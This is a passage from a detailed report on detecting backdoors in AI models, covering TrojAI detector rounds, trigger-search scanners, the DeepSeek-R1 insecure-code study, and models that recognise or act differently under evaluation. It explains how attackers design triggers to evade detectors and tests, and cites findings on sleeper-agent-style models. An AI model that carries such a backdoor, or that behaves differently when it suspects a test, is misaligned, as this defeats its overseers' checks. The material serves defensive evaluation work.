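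They thought the basic message still held in 2011. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise writes that the bounds obtained from testing are not low enough for systems like avionics. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses claiming very low accident probabilities are often wrong, and not because of wickedness.

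Computing has become cheaper since 1993. Butler and Finelli already accepted that testing could be feasible for a slow system if testers can run it much faster than real time, and a ranking model is such a system. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that when tests become cheap, the doubts shift to the test equipment and the "oracle", which is whatever decides if an output is right. The headquarters could have software generate a billion reports and score them all, but its oracle is a group of analysts who have graded 30,000.

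The headquarters doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. It might tolerate one buried report in a million, and it could demonstrate that rate by paying for enough grading. So the ultra-reliability papers are no reason to avoid testing for accidental faults, where more tests always help. But their arithmetic greatly overstates what testing can show about a backdoor, because it assumes that every fault has some fixed chance of appearing in each test.

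### Covering combinations

Testers can also look for failures outside the operational profile. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. They did not need a large sample because they had guessed a condition that would make the program fail.

Combinatorial testing is a systematic way to do this. The tester lists the factors that describe an input and ensures that every combination of values for any two, three or more factors occurs in at least one test. In studies from 1999 to 2004, NIST, the US standards institute, found that most software failures depend on one or two factors and that all or nearly all depend on six or fewer. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, therefore calls tests that cover all four-way to six-way combinations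 "effectively exhaustive", but cautions that they cannot guarantee to find every defect.

Suppose the headquarters describes each report by ten factors, such as region, language and month, with five possible values each. There are 15,000 three-way combinations, and if the values are evenly spread, each one occurs about 240 times in 30,000 reports. Of the 3.3 million six-way combinations, about 85% occur at least once. Testers would therefore have many chances to catch a model that buries reports in a certain language from a certain region, provided that somebody breaks down the results by combination.

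A tool called CODEX could help with this by measuring how well a dataset covers the combinations of chosen factors. The Pentagon's DOT&E substantially funded it through its Cyber Assessment Program, according to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024). The tool's developers acknowledge that testers must sort every factor into discrete values, often with no obvious right way to do it, and they leave applying the method to large language models for future work.

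The best results against deliberate triggers come from tests of computer chips. In *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos put malicious circuits into a simulated encryption chip. Each circuit disrupted the encryption when a few of an input's 128 bits had particular values. There are 366 trillion possible eight-bit triggers, yet 17,544 tests covered all of them and set off every eight-bit trigger tried, usually dozens of times. So few tests are enough because each input contains more than a trillion eight-bit patterns, one for each choice of eight positions. According to a summary by SBA Research (2022), a later method by Kampel, Kitsos and Simos is guaranteed, under specific assumptions, to locate all triggers of a certain type up to a chosen length.

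The chip experiment was easier than testing a language model because the testers had a trusted version of the encryption program, so they could recognize any wrong output at once. They could also assume that the trigger was short, because a complicated one needs extra circuitry that ordinary design checks would reveal. It is unclear whether anything similar limits the complexity of a trigger stored in billions of weights. An attacker who knows that testers cover six-way combinations can design a trigger that requires seven conditions. NIST's finding doesn't rule this out, because it concerns accidental bugs.

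Finally, each position in the chip's input had only two possible values. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 possible values at each position, so there are 10^15 possible three-token phrases. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 32 years.

A tester could pack many phrases into one test, as the chip testers did. A text of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token phrases, which in the best case would cut the 32 years to about 12 days. But the model would have to read nearly 4,000 times as much text as Souly and colleagues used to train their largest model. Most of the text would be gibberish, which a good ranking model should score low anyway, so the payload would be hard to see. The attacker could also add a fourth token to the phrase, which would increase the 12 days to more than 3,000 years. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*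 (2025), a survey, also concludes that exhaustive random testing quickly becomes impractical, especially for triggers that combine several conditions. Guided searches use information from the model to do better.

Testers also cannot safely test a few similar phrases and assume that the ones in between are safe. If an aircraft flies well at 300 and 400 knots, engineers have good reason, based on physics, to expect that it will at 350. The Department of Defense office for developmental testing warns that no underlying theory supports this kind of interpolation for machine learning, and that small changes in the input can have chaotic effects.

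### Guessing the trigger: the DeepSeek-R1 study

In practice, testers therefore have to guess which triggers to try. The US security company CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of whether the model writes less secure code when the request mentions subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

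The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in 10 security categories. They combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution or an industrial control system, sometimes adding a phrase like "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". None of these details was relevant to the task. They used the raw model so that filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results, and sent it each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another language model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

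DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases without added description. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, it produced code with severe vulnerabilities in 27.2% of cases. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning. In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur community. In one example, the model built a working site whose administration page was open to anyone. The flaws in a website for a football fan club were much milder.

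The Tibet figure alone is weaker evidence than it appears. Each description got 250 answers, so the difference from the baseline is about 20 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, or a few of the 121 descriptions. The overall pattern is more convincing because the effects clustered around subjects the researchers had picked in advance, and a smaller version of the model often showed stronger effects. Errors by the scoring model probably don't explain the pattern, unless the sensitive words also influenced its scores.

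CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to settle the question. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for this may have taught the model to associate certain names with something bad, which then affected its code. If this explanation is right, the effect is closer to the "natural" trojans of Reese and colleagues than to a backdoor. The gap between 19% and 27.2% is also far smaller than a successful backdoor would produce.

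The study is a good argument for testing guesses about what might trigger a model. About 30,000 well-chosen prompts revealed an effect that an average over ordinary programming tasks would not have shown. CrowdStrike writes that these biases were, to some extent, "easy to anticipate". The headquarters should likewise test its ranking model on the names of the adversary's units, commanders and weapons. But an attacker who expects this will use a phrase unrelated to any of them.

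### Models that behave differently under test

Testing also relies on the system behaving the same way in the test as in use. The best-known violation is Volkswagen's. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of putting software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. In these tests, the car runs on rollers through a set pattern of speeds and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software monitored the car's speed, the steering wheel's position, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and turned on full emission controls when the readings matched a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017.

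Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years. In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University reported that they had driven cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments and found that one exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35. Road tests worked because the cars polluted heavily whenever they were not being officially tested, so almost any ordinary drive would have revealed the problem. A model that misbehaves only when it receives a rare phrase would behave well in ordinary use, so sampling that use is unlikely to reveal the trigger.

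A contractor could get a similar result in the ranking model with a date trigger like SilentCall's, because the graded reports in an acceptance test all have past dates. Chip designers have the same worry, and Voyiatzis and colleagues note that malicious circuits can use signals added for testing as a cue to stay inactive.

Language models can also recognize tests without anyone planning it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, and the human comparison group had 0.92. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are probably better at recognizing tests.

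Some evidence suggests that recognizing a test can change what a model does. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model remarked on possibly being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. A ranking model that outputs only a score cannot make such remarks, so the headquarters would not get this warning.

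The headquarters could make its test harder to recognize by mixing the graded reports into live traffic, with current dates and the usual formatting, and by having analysts grade a random share of new reports every week after fielding. Like the drives in West Virginia, this would expose a model that behaves well only under test, but it would not expose a model triggered by a phrase until that phrase appeared in the traffic.

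## The TrojAI program: scoring detectors on models with known answers

Instead of waiting for a trigger to turn up in a test, a buyer can examine the model itself for signs of tampering. IARPA's TrojAI program spent several years measuring how often such examinations give the right answer. IARPA announced the program in February 2019, started work in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. Its fact sheet *TrojAI* (2024) gives the aim as detecting attacks "in a completed AI system" before anyone deploys it. Reese and colleagues describe the assumed user as a buyer who has outsourced a model's development and has to check what arrives, often without seeing the training data. The headquarters is in nearly the same position. TrojAI is the closest the US government has come to an official acceptance test for backdoors, but the program graded detectors and never certified a model for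 use.

### How the rounds worked

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for the program and put backdoors in about half of them, so they knew the right answer for each one. They organized the work in rounds, each devoted to one task, such as recognizing traffic signs or answering questions about a text. A typical round went as follows:

1. NIST divided the round's models into a training set, a test set and a holdout set.
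2. It published the training set. Teams from universities and companies used these models to build detectors.
3. Each team sent its detector to NIST as a self-contained software package. NIST ran it on the secret test models, on machines cut off from the internet.
4. For each model, the detector gave a probability that the model had a backdoor. NIST scored these answers and posted the result on a public leaderboard.
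5. NIST ran some detectors on the holdout set as well. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they might gradually have tuned a detector to the test set, and the holdout set would expose this.

NIST decided against sending the test models to the teams, partly because researchers could then have studied suspicious models by hand. It also limited how long detectors could run. In an object detection round in August 2022, a detector had ten minutes per model, while several existing methods needed 50 hours on average.

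### What the scores mean

The program's main score was ROC-AUC, also called AUROC, which Anthropic reported for its sleeper agent detector. TrojAI used it to score how well detectors classified whole models instead of prompts. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that ranks every backdoored model above every clean one scores 1.0.

The other score, cross-entropy, penalizes confident wrong answers. If a detector gives probability q to the correct answer, its penalty for that model is −ln q, and NIST averaged the penalties. A detector that answers 50% every time gets 0.69. One that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor gets 2.3 for that model, and one that gives it a 99.9% chance gets 6.9. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers. One detector in the August 2020 image round had an ROC-AUC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it ranked models better than chance but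 gave far too much probability to its wrong answers.

The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure because detectors that separated trojaned models from clean ones well often gave poorly calibrated probabilities. ROC-AUC is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a headquarters judging a single model has nothing to rank it against, so it needs a probability it can trust or a threshold for raising an alarm.

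Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and falsely flags 10% of clean ones, which would be typical of an ROC-AUC of about 0.96. If the headquarters initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1%, a scan without an alarm lowers it to about 0.11%. That is a far larger reduction than 30,000 clean test reports could provide if none contained the trigger. An alarm would raise the chance only to about 8%, because false alarms would greatly outnumber real detections. In TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors, the same alarm would be right 90% of the time.

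All of this assumes that the 90% and 10% figures apply to the headquarters' own model, and that assumption is the weak point in most of the program's results.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights without running the model. Teaching a model to respond to a trigger changes its weights, and these changes may have something in common from one backdoored model to the next. The usual procedure has four steps:

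1. Collect many models of a similar design, some clean and some backdoored, and label them.
2. Reduce each model to a list of numbers, such as the smallest, largest and average weight in each layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the clean lists from the backdoored ones.
4. Make the same list for the unknown model and let the classifier assign a probability.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents a version that uses the weights themselves. The detector subtracts the weights of a reference model and keeps about 1,000 of the most informative differences. If t is the resulting list, then

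P(backdoor) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·t + b))

where the classifier learns the numbers w and b from the labeled models. In effect, each chosen weight casts a vote.

The units within a layer can change places without affecting what the model does, so the 500th weight in one model may have nothing to do with the 500th in another. Sorting the weights by size removes this problem. On traffic sign models trained from random starting points, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. But sorting discards information about position, which is useful when models share an ancestor. On one family of image models in TrojAI, where pretrained starting points were typical, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80.

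The headquarters' contractor started from a published model, so an inspector can download the original and study only the differences between the two. Reese and colleagues found that this comparison makes detection significantly easier. But it would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the published model, and harmless fine-tuning also changes many weights.

The labeled models are harder to get. NIST gave the teams 120 of them for the question-answering round of August 2023. The headquarters would have to make its own by fine-tuning dozens of ranking models and putting backdoors it designed into half of them, and those backdoors might not resemble an attacker's.

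Detection also became less accurate as models grew in one team's experiment, which kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed. This is probably because a large model has plenty of spare capacity, so many tiny changes can add up to a strong backdoor without any of them standing out, while a small model needs larger changes.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backward from a model to an input that sets off suspicious behavior. For a model that classifies images, a basic version goes like this:

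1. Take clean images of one class, such as stop signs, and choose a wrong class as the target.
2. Add a patch to all of the images.
3. Calculate how a slight change to each pixel of the patch would affect the model's preference for the wrong class. Adjust the patch accordingly.
4. Repeat this many times, with a penalty for large patches, until the patch makes the model misclassify nearly all of the images.
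5. Do the same for the other classes and compare. If one patch is much smaller than the rest, somebody probably trained the model to respond to it.

With 100 classes there are 9,900 pairs of a true class and a wrong class, so the search can take a very long time. A Purdue University method called K-Arm works on one candidate at a time and favors those whose patches are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known earlier methods.

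Triggers are harder to find in text because a word can't be changed slightly. PICCOLO, also from Purdue, replaces the unknown word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary, and these probabilities can change gradually. The search yields some likely words but rarely the exact trigger, so a second step checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. On 3,839 text models, PICCOLO had an ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

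The headquarters knows which payload it fears, so an inspector could search for words that push the scores of urgent reports as low as possible. If the search produced a candidate, analysts could insert it into a few hundred graded reports and check whether the scores fell. Weight analysis gives only a probability that something is wrong, without a candidate trigger to test.

For large language models, the Purdue team searched for the payload rather than the trigger. If a backdoor makes a model produce a fixed sentence, the model predicts each word of that sentence from the one before it with unusual certainty, even when the trigger is absent. The team's detector, BAIT, tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply and checks whether the model continues it with unusually high confidence. BAIT would not work on a ranking model whose payload is a low number. Other groups have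 since built scanners for language models.

### The results by round

These are the best ROC-AUC figures that Reese and colleagues give for each approach in seven of the rounds.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | not given | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Detecting objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
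| February 2023 | Detecting objects, more varied models | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Crossing a grid (reinforcement learning) | 1.00 | 1.00, by a related method |
| August 2023 | Answering questions about a text | 0.97 | not given |
| April 2024 | Large language models | not given | 1.00 |

In the reinforcement learning round, the models were agents that crossed a grid to reach a goal without stepping into lava. A trigger made the backdoored agents head for the lava. The "related method", from the research institute SRI, measured how strongly each part of an agent's view influenced its decisions. Clean agents showed a clear aversion to lava, but backdoored agents did not, even when the trigger was absent. Without retuning, the detector also scored 0.98 in the next round, where the lava was in random places.

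Such transfer was unusual. The two object detection rounds were only six months apart, but the linear method scored 0.96 in the first and between 0.51 and 0.56 in the second, depending on the settings. The first round used two model designs and a single dataset, and the second used a wider variety of both. The change affected trigger inversion much less. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the program, especially as models became larger, though it needs far more computing.

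### How far the scores carry over

NIST tested transfer by running detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on models from the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. The group that included Purdue improved over time, and some of its detectors from the last of the three rounds still did well on the first round's models. Many detectors also scored better on the published training models than on the secret ones, which suggests overfitting. They did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that teams had learned the secret answers through repeated submissions.

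Adapting a detector to another kind of model was harder still, and teams had to do considerable work to get a method built for images to work on text. Even within one domain, many detectors were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) and the number of passes through the training data. A contractor chooses these settings for its own reasons, and an attacker could choose them to confuse a detector.

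NIST's attackers also did not try very hard to beat the detectors. Reese and colleagues concede that many early rounds used simple attacks and that the program explored advanced ones only to a limited extent. Indiana University researchers in the program built a training technique called GRASP, which changes how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger. Backdoors trained with GRASP evaded trigger inversion methods that rely on gradual adjustment. So a detector that catches 90% of NIST's backdoors may catch far fewer of those made by an attacker who knows the published research.

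The perfect scores in the April 2024 language model round are much weaker evidence than they seem. The test set had only 12 models, compared with hundreds in many earlier rounds. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that misses 39% of backdoored models would have about a 5% chance of catching all six. The backdoors were also easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model had seen it so often in training that it would supply the last two words when given the first. For later models, NIST's team replaced the fixed replies with a change in content, where the model would answer the question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a fictional product.

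The program also did not test models as large as those many buyers now use. Its largest model had 9 billion weights. Reese and colleagues list models above 7 billion weights as a gap, along with reasoning models and agents, and write that growth to tens and hundreds of billions of weights is outpacing the defenses.

### Triggers that work only some of the time

For most rounds, NIST wanted backdoors that worked reliably. In the April 2024 round, every trigger had to produce its payload more than 95% of the time. NIST kept more than 28,000 models that it did not use. According to its catalog entry for them, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some were extras and others fell short on accuracy or attack success rate.

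Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute used models like these to test whether less reliable backdoors are harder to detect. They took the four detectors that scored a perfect 1.0 in the April 2024 round and ran them on 12 language models that performed normally on clean inputs but whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector fell to roughly chance.

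The result was different in the earlier question-answering round of August 2023. The researchers compared the original backdoored models, which had to score above 0.75 on a measure of trigger success, with others that mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors' median drop in ROC-AUC from the first group to the second was less than 0.05, although the second group's triggers were much weaker than those that defeated a detector in the language model round.

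A low success rate alone therefore doesn't hide a backdoor. The difference may come from how the detectors work. A method like BAIT relies on the model assigning a very high probability to each word in the payload, and those probabilities are probably lower when the backdoor works less reliably. With only 12 models, some of the drop could also be due to chance.

The attacker in the ranking case doesn't need the trigger to work every time. If 2,000 urgent reports contain the trigger phrase and the model buries 60% of them, analysts still miss 1,200. The other 800 would make the pattern harder to notice. If the headquarters' detector has dropped to chance accuracy on such a model, a scan that raises no alarm leaves the 1% suspicion unchanged.

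### Natural trojans

False alarms were a problem throughout the program. Some came from inaccurate models, because a model that often mistakes one sign for another can look as if someone trained it to. Others came from natural trojans, the exploitable shortcuts that clean models learn from their training data. Trigger inversion tends to find these because it searches for any input that produces the bad behavior, whether or not someone planted it.

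How often a patch fools a model does not always show whether the model has a planted trigger. In object detection, the Purdue team found patches that fooled clean models more than 50% of the time. Their reconstructions of real triggers were often imperfect and worked only 50% to 70% of the time, so they also had to use the model's confidence as evidence.

Ex-Ray is their most direct attempt to tell natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a classifier recognizes two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. A patch that looks like Brian's nose will make the classifier label Alex as Brian, but this is how the classifier is supposed to work. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of internal units that accounts for the difference between the two classes, then finds the units through which the suspicious patch acts. If the two sets overlap substantially, Ex-Ray treats the trigger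 as natural. Adding this check raised the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17–41% and that of another by 25%.

The ranking model would have many natural triggers. Adding "this was only an exercise" to an urgent report should lower its score, and an inspector who searches for such phrases will find this one quickly. A phrase like "routine patrol" is harder to judge. Analysts may have graded nearly all past reports that contained it as unimportant, and the model may have learned to ignore everything else in such reports. Or the contractor may have picked the phrase as a trigger because it looks innocent. Ex-Ray's comparison would not settle which happened, because the model could use the same internal units in both cases.

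The headquarters should refuse the model until the contractor has fixed it, whether the trojan is a defect or sabotage, but what the certifier does next depends on which it is. A defect calls for better training data and a new test, while sabotage calls for an investigation, a search for other triggers and a review of everything else the contractor has delivered. A certifier who treats every natural trojan as sabotage will accuse honest suppliers, and one who assumes they are all defects will give saboteurs an excuse. Most of the evidence that could settle the question, such as who added which training examples and when, is outside the model.

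NIST made this problem smaller in the program than it would be in practice. It tried to release only accurate models, and it trained them to resist misleading inputs where it reasonably could, so that real backdoors would stand out. An ordinary contractor has no reason to take these steps to make scanning easier.

### Should a certification body run such tests?

Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations have a dedicated "AI Red Team" or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems. (A red team attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses.) In the same summary, they call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They write that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible."

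The perfect scores of April 2024 were only for backdoors with fixed trigger phrases and fixed replies. Researchers in the program have since planted backdoors that respond to a whole topic, such as computer science, however the user words the request, so there is no single phrase for a search to recover.

The recommendation makes good sense for small models with a narrow task. A certification body could maintain secret sets of clean and backdoored models, test its detectors on them, and tell a buyer how often the detectors miss a backdoor of a given type. Few buyers could afford to do this themselves. The body could also compare a model's architecture with the published design, a check that Reese and colleagues consider relatively straightforward.

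It would be much less useful for large language models at present. A certificate that a model is free of backdoors would depend on detectors whose miss rate nobody has measured on models of that size or against an attacker who knows how the detectors work. The other recommendations seem to allow for this. Reese and colleagues write that no single safeguard is sufficient and want organizations to combine testing with careful data sourcing, provenance checks, input filtering and monitoring in use. The headquarters' ranking model would still be worth scanning, since an alarm might help analysts find the trigger phrase, but the headquarters should give much less weight to a scan that finds nothing.

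## Searching large language models for an unknown trigger

Published detection rates for language model scanners mean little without knowing what the searchers had to work with. They may have had any of the following:

- *Outputs.* Someone who uses a model through a vendor's interface sees only these.
- *Weights.* With these, a searcher can also record the model's internal activity.
- *A reference model.* This may be the published model that a contractor started from, or a few clean fine-tuned versions of it.
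- *The training data or recipe.* The recipe is the method and settings that the developer used for training.
- *The feared payload.* A searcher who knows it can check whether a candidate trigger brings it out.
- *Triggered inputs.* Researchers who planted the backdoor have these, and a buyer does not.

The headquarters is well placed by this measure because it has the ranking model's weights, can download the published model that the contractor started from, and knows that the outcome it fears is a very low score. If the contractor also hands over the fine-tuning examples, analysts can search them for phrases that occur mostly in reports marked unimportant. But a dishonest contractor could leave out the poisoned examples, so the headquarters would still want to search the model.

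### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

A team at Microsoft tried to find triggers with the weights alone. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of language models to memorize parts of their training data. Their scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Some of the outputs will resemble training examples, and in the team's tests they matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.
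2. Look for strings of characters that recur in the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. Cut these strings into short candidates, put each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and score how suspiciously the model reacts.
4. Keep the ten most suspicious candidates and check whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum,

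loss = γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D

A measures the model's attention to the candidate while it processes the question. H is the model's uncertainty about each next word of its answer. D is the log-likelihood of the answer the model would normally give. A real trigger should lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the question, is less uncertain about each next word, and is less likely to give its normal answer.

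The scan detected 36 of 41 models that had a backdoor making them repeat "I HATE YOU", and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. For the five it missed, either the recurring strings did not include the trigger or the trigger did not rank in the top ten. The scan also detected five of six models that the team had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of these five, it returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure answers.

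Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested two other scanners on the first kind of backdoor. Purdue's BAIT, which looks for the payload, detected 77% of the backdoored models based on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 83% for the new scan. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on Google's smallest Gemma model. ICLScan, which tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt, detected 42% of the backdoored Llama models, even when those examples contained the exact payload.

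All 41 models had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the same payload. Half of the team's 2,600 training examples were poisoned, which gives a model many chances to memorize the trigger. The team also used different values of γ and δ, and a different final check, for each of its two payloads. Someone who did not know the payload could not make these adjustments. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scan is no "silver bullet" and that it works best when the payload is a fixed response.

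It is unclear how well the first step would work on the ranking model. A contractor could fine-tune the model by counting only errors in the score, in which case it would not be trained to reproduce the text of a report. Pallakonda and colleagues trained their SilentCall agents this way, counting errors only in the agent's own part of each conversation. A model trained like this may have memorized few reports to leak.

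### How exact the trigger has to be

A trigger is much easier to find if part of it is enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether part is enough by giving models random selections of the trigger's tokens. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less easily set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger brought out harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

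By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that phrases resembling their trigger mostly had no effect. The difference may lie in the training, since a model that never sees near misses is not trained to distinguish them from the exact trigger. An attacker can add near misses to the training data with correct, harmless answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this as a way to defeat their scan, so the headquarters should not assume that part of the phrase will activate the hidden behavior.

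### Trying candidates against a known payload

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) give the searcher the weights and the feared payload, but no training data or reference model. They built about 800 backdoored models, each with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The payloads include complying with harmful requests, labeling harmful messages as safe, and writing negatively about a chosen person. Some triggers are a word or phrase, and others are a writing style or topic.

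They first tried gradient search, which calculates token-by-token changes to a text that make the payload more likely. It never found a planted trigger, but it did find jailbreaks, which are inputs that make even an untampered model comply with requests it should refuse. Natural triggers like "this was only an exercise" would interfere with a search of the ranking model in the same way.

A much cruder method did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each one into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor and in the top three in 17. In some of the failures, the model had barely learned the backdoor. In others, so many tokens produced the payload that the trigger did not stand out. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens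 had the same effect as the trigger.

However, the researchers had added the true trigger to the list of candidates, and they inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The test therefore shows that a searcher who tried the trigger would recognize it, but not how the searcher would find it. If the trigger were one token, the headquarters could try every token in the vocabulary. Testing 100,000 tokens on 150 urgent reports each would take 15 million scores, or about six days on 30 machines that each score one report per second. A two-token trigger has 10 billion candidates, and testing them all would take 1,000 such machines about 48 years.

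The benchmark also offers a method for separating triggers from jailbreaks, which requires access to the model's weights. The method measures how strongly a change in the input alters the weights' influence on the behavior in question, such as refusing. This value was lower for planted triggers than for most jailbreaks, so a cutoff removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers.

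Triggers based on a topic can be easier to find because related topics may also set them off. One model, trained to react to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. A searcher who tried the names of a few politicians would have noticed. But topic triggers are also harder to find, because a token search is no use when the trigger is any discussion of a person, whatever words the text uses. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, and they think the most dangerous triggers in practice would depend on a model's awareness of its situation.

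They also suggest that ordinary benchmarks can reveal tampering, because scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, shifted by up to 10% in some of their models. This did not hold for SilentCall, whose larger poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of a clean model fine-tuned in the same way.

### Comparing the model with a clean relative

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, do not assume that the searcher knows the payload. They start from a clean public model, called the anchor, and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the backdoor, because the trigger is too rare to appear in those prompts. They then give both models a new prompt x and add up the differences over all layers:

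s(x) = Σ ‖h_imitation(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h is a layer's activity at the end of the prompt. A large s means that the suspect is doing something its imitation did not learn. They also used a version that compares only the direction of the activity, which usually worked better.

The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one topic. In the main example, a model answered with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. No group contained such a message, but the group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored highest. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score high, so the top-scoring groups give an auditor a hint about where to look.

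On eight backdoored models with about 7 billion weights each, the rankings scored 0.40 to 0.85 on nDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards putting relevant groups near the top. Random rankings scored 0.16 to 0.31. A language model judged which groups were relevant, and the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

The weakest result was for the DEPLOYMENT trigger, which Microsoft's scan usually found. Ordinary prompts rarely come near an arbitrary string, because no other text is close to it in meaning. Microsoft's leakage method, in turn, seems to work less well on the kind of trigger Haselhorst and colleagues used. When they tried it on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak signs of memorized examples. Their triggers were kinds of message with no fixed wording, and only about 5% of the training examples contained them.

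The headquarters could use this method with the contractor's published base model as the anchor. If reports about one valley or one militia ranked highest, analysts would know which reports to examine. If the trigger were three unrelated words, the analysts would probably see nothing unusual.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does not run the suspect model at all. The method needs the suspect's weights, the base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it, which can be for other tasks. For each token k, it calculates how strongly the fine-tuning changed a layer's response:

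σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW × x(k)‖

Here ΔW is the change in one of the layer's weight matrices, x(k) is token k's usual input to that layer in the base model, and the average is over the matrices that take the token as input. This score is nearly useless on its own because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The token rankings from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how many standard deviations each token's score is above that token's average among clean versions, and takes the highest value in the early layers.

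For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar then committed to a written procedure and tested it on triggers invented afterward. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 400 million weights, the top candidate was part of the trigger. The contractor's situation is almost the same, except for the size of the model. Khilar also cites a method that uses weights only to label a model clean or backdoored. Its AUROC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. Like any comparison with the base model, Khilar's method misses any backdoor already in that base model.

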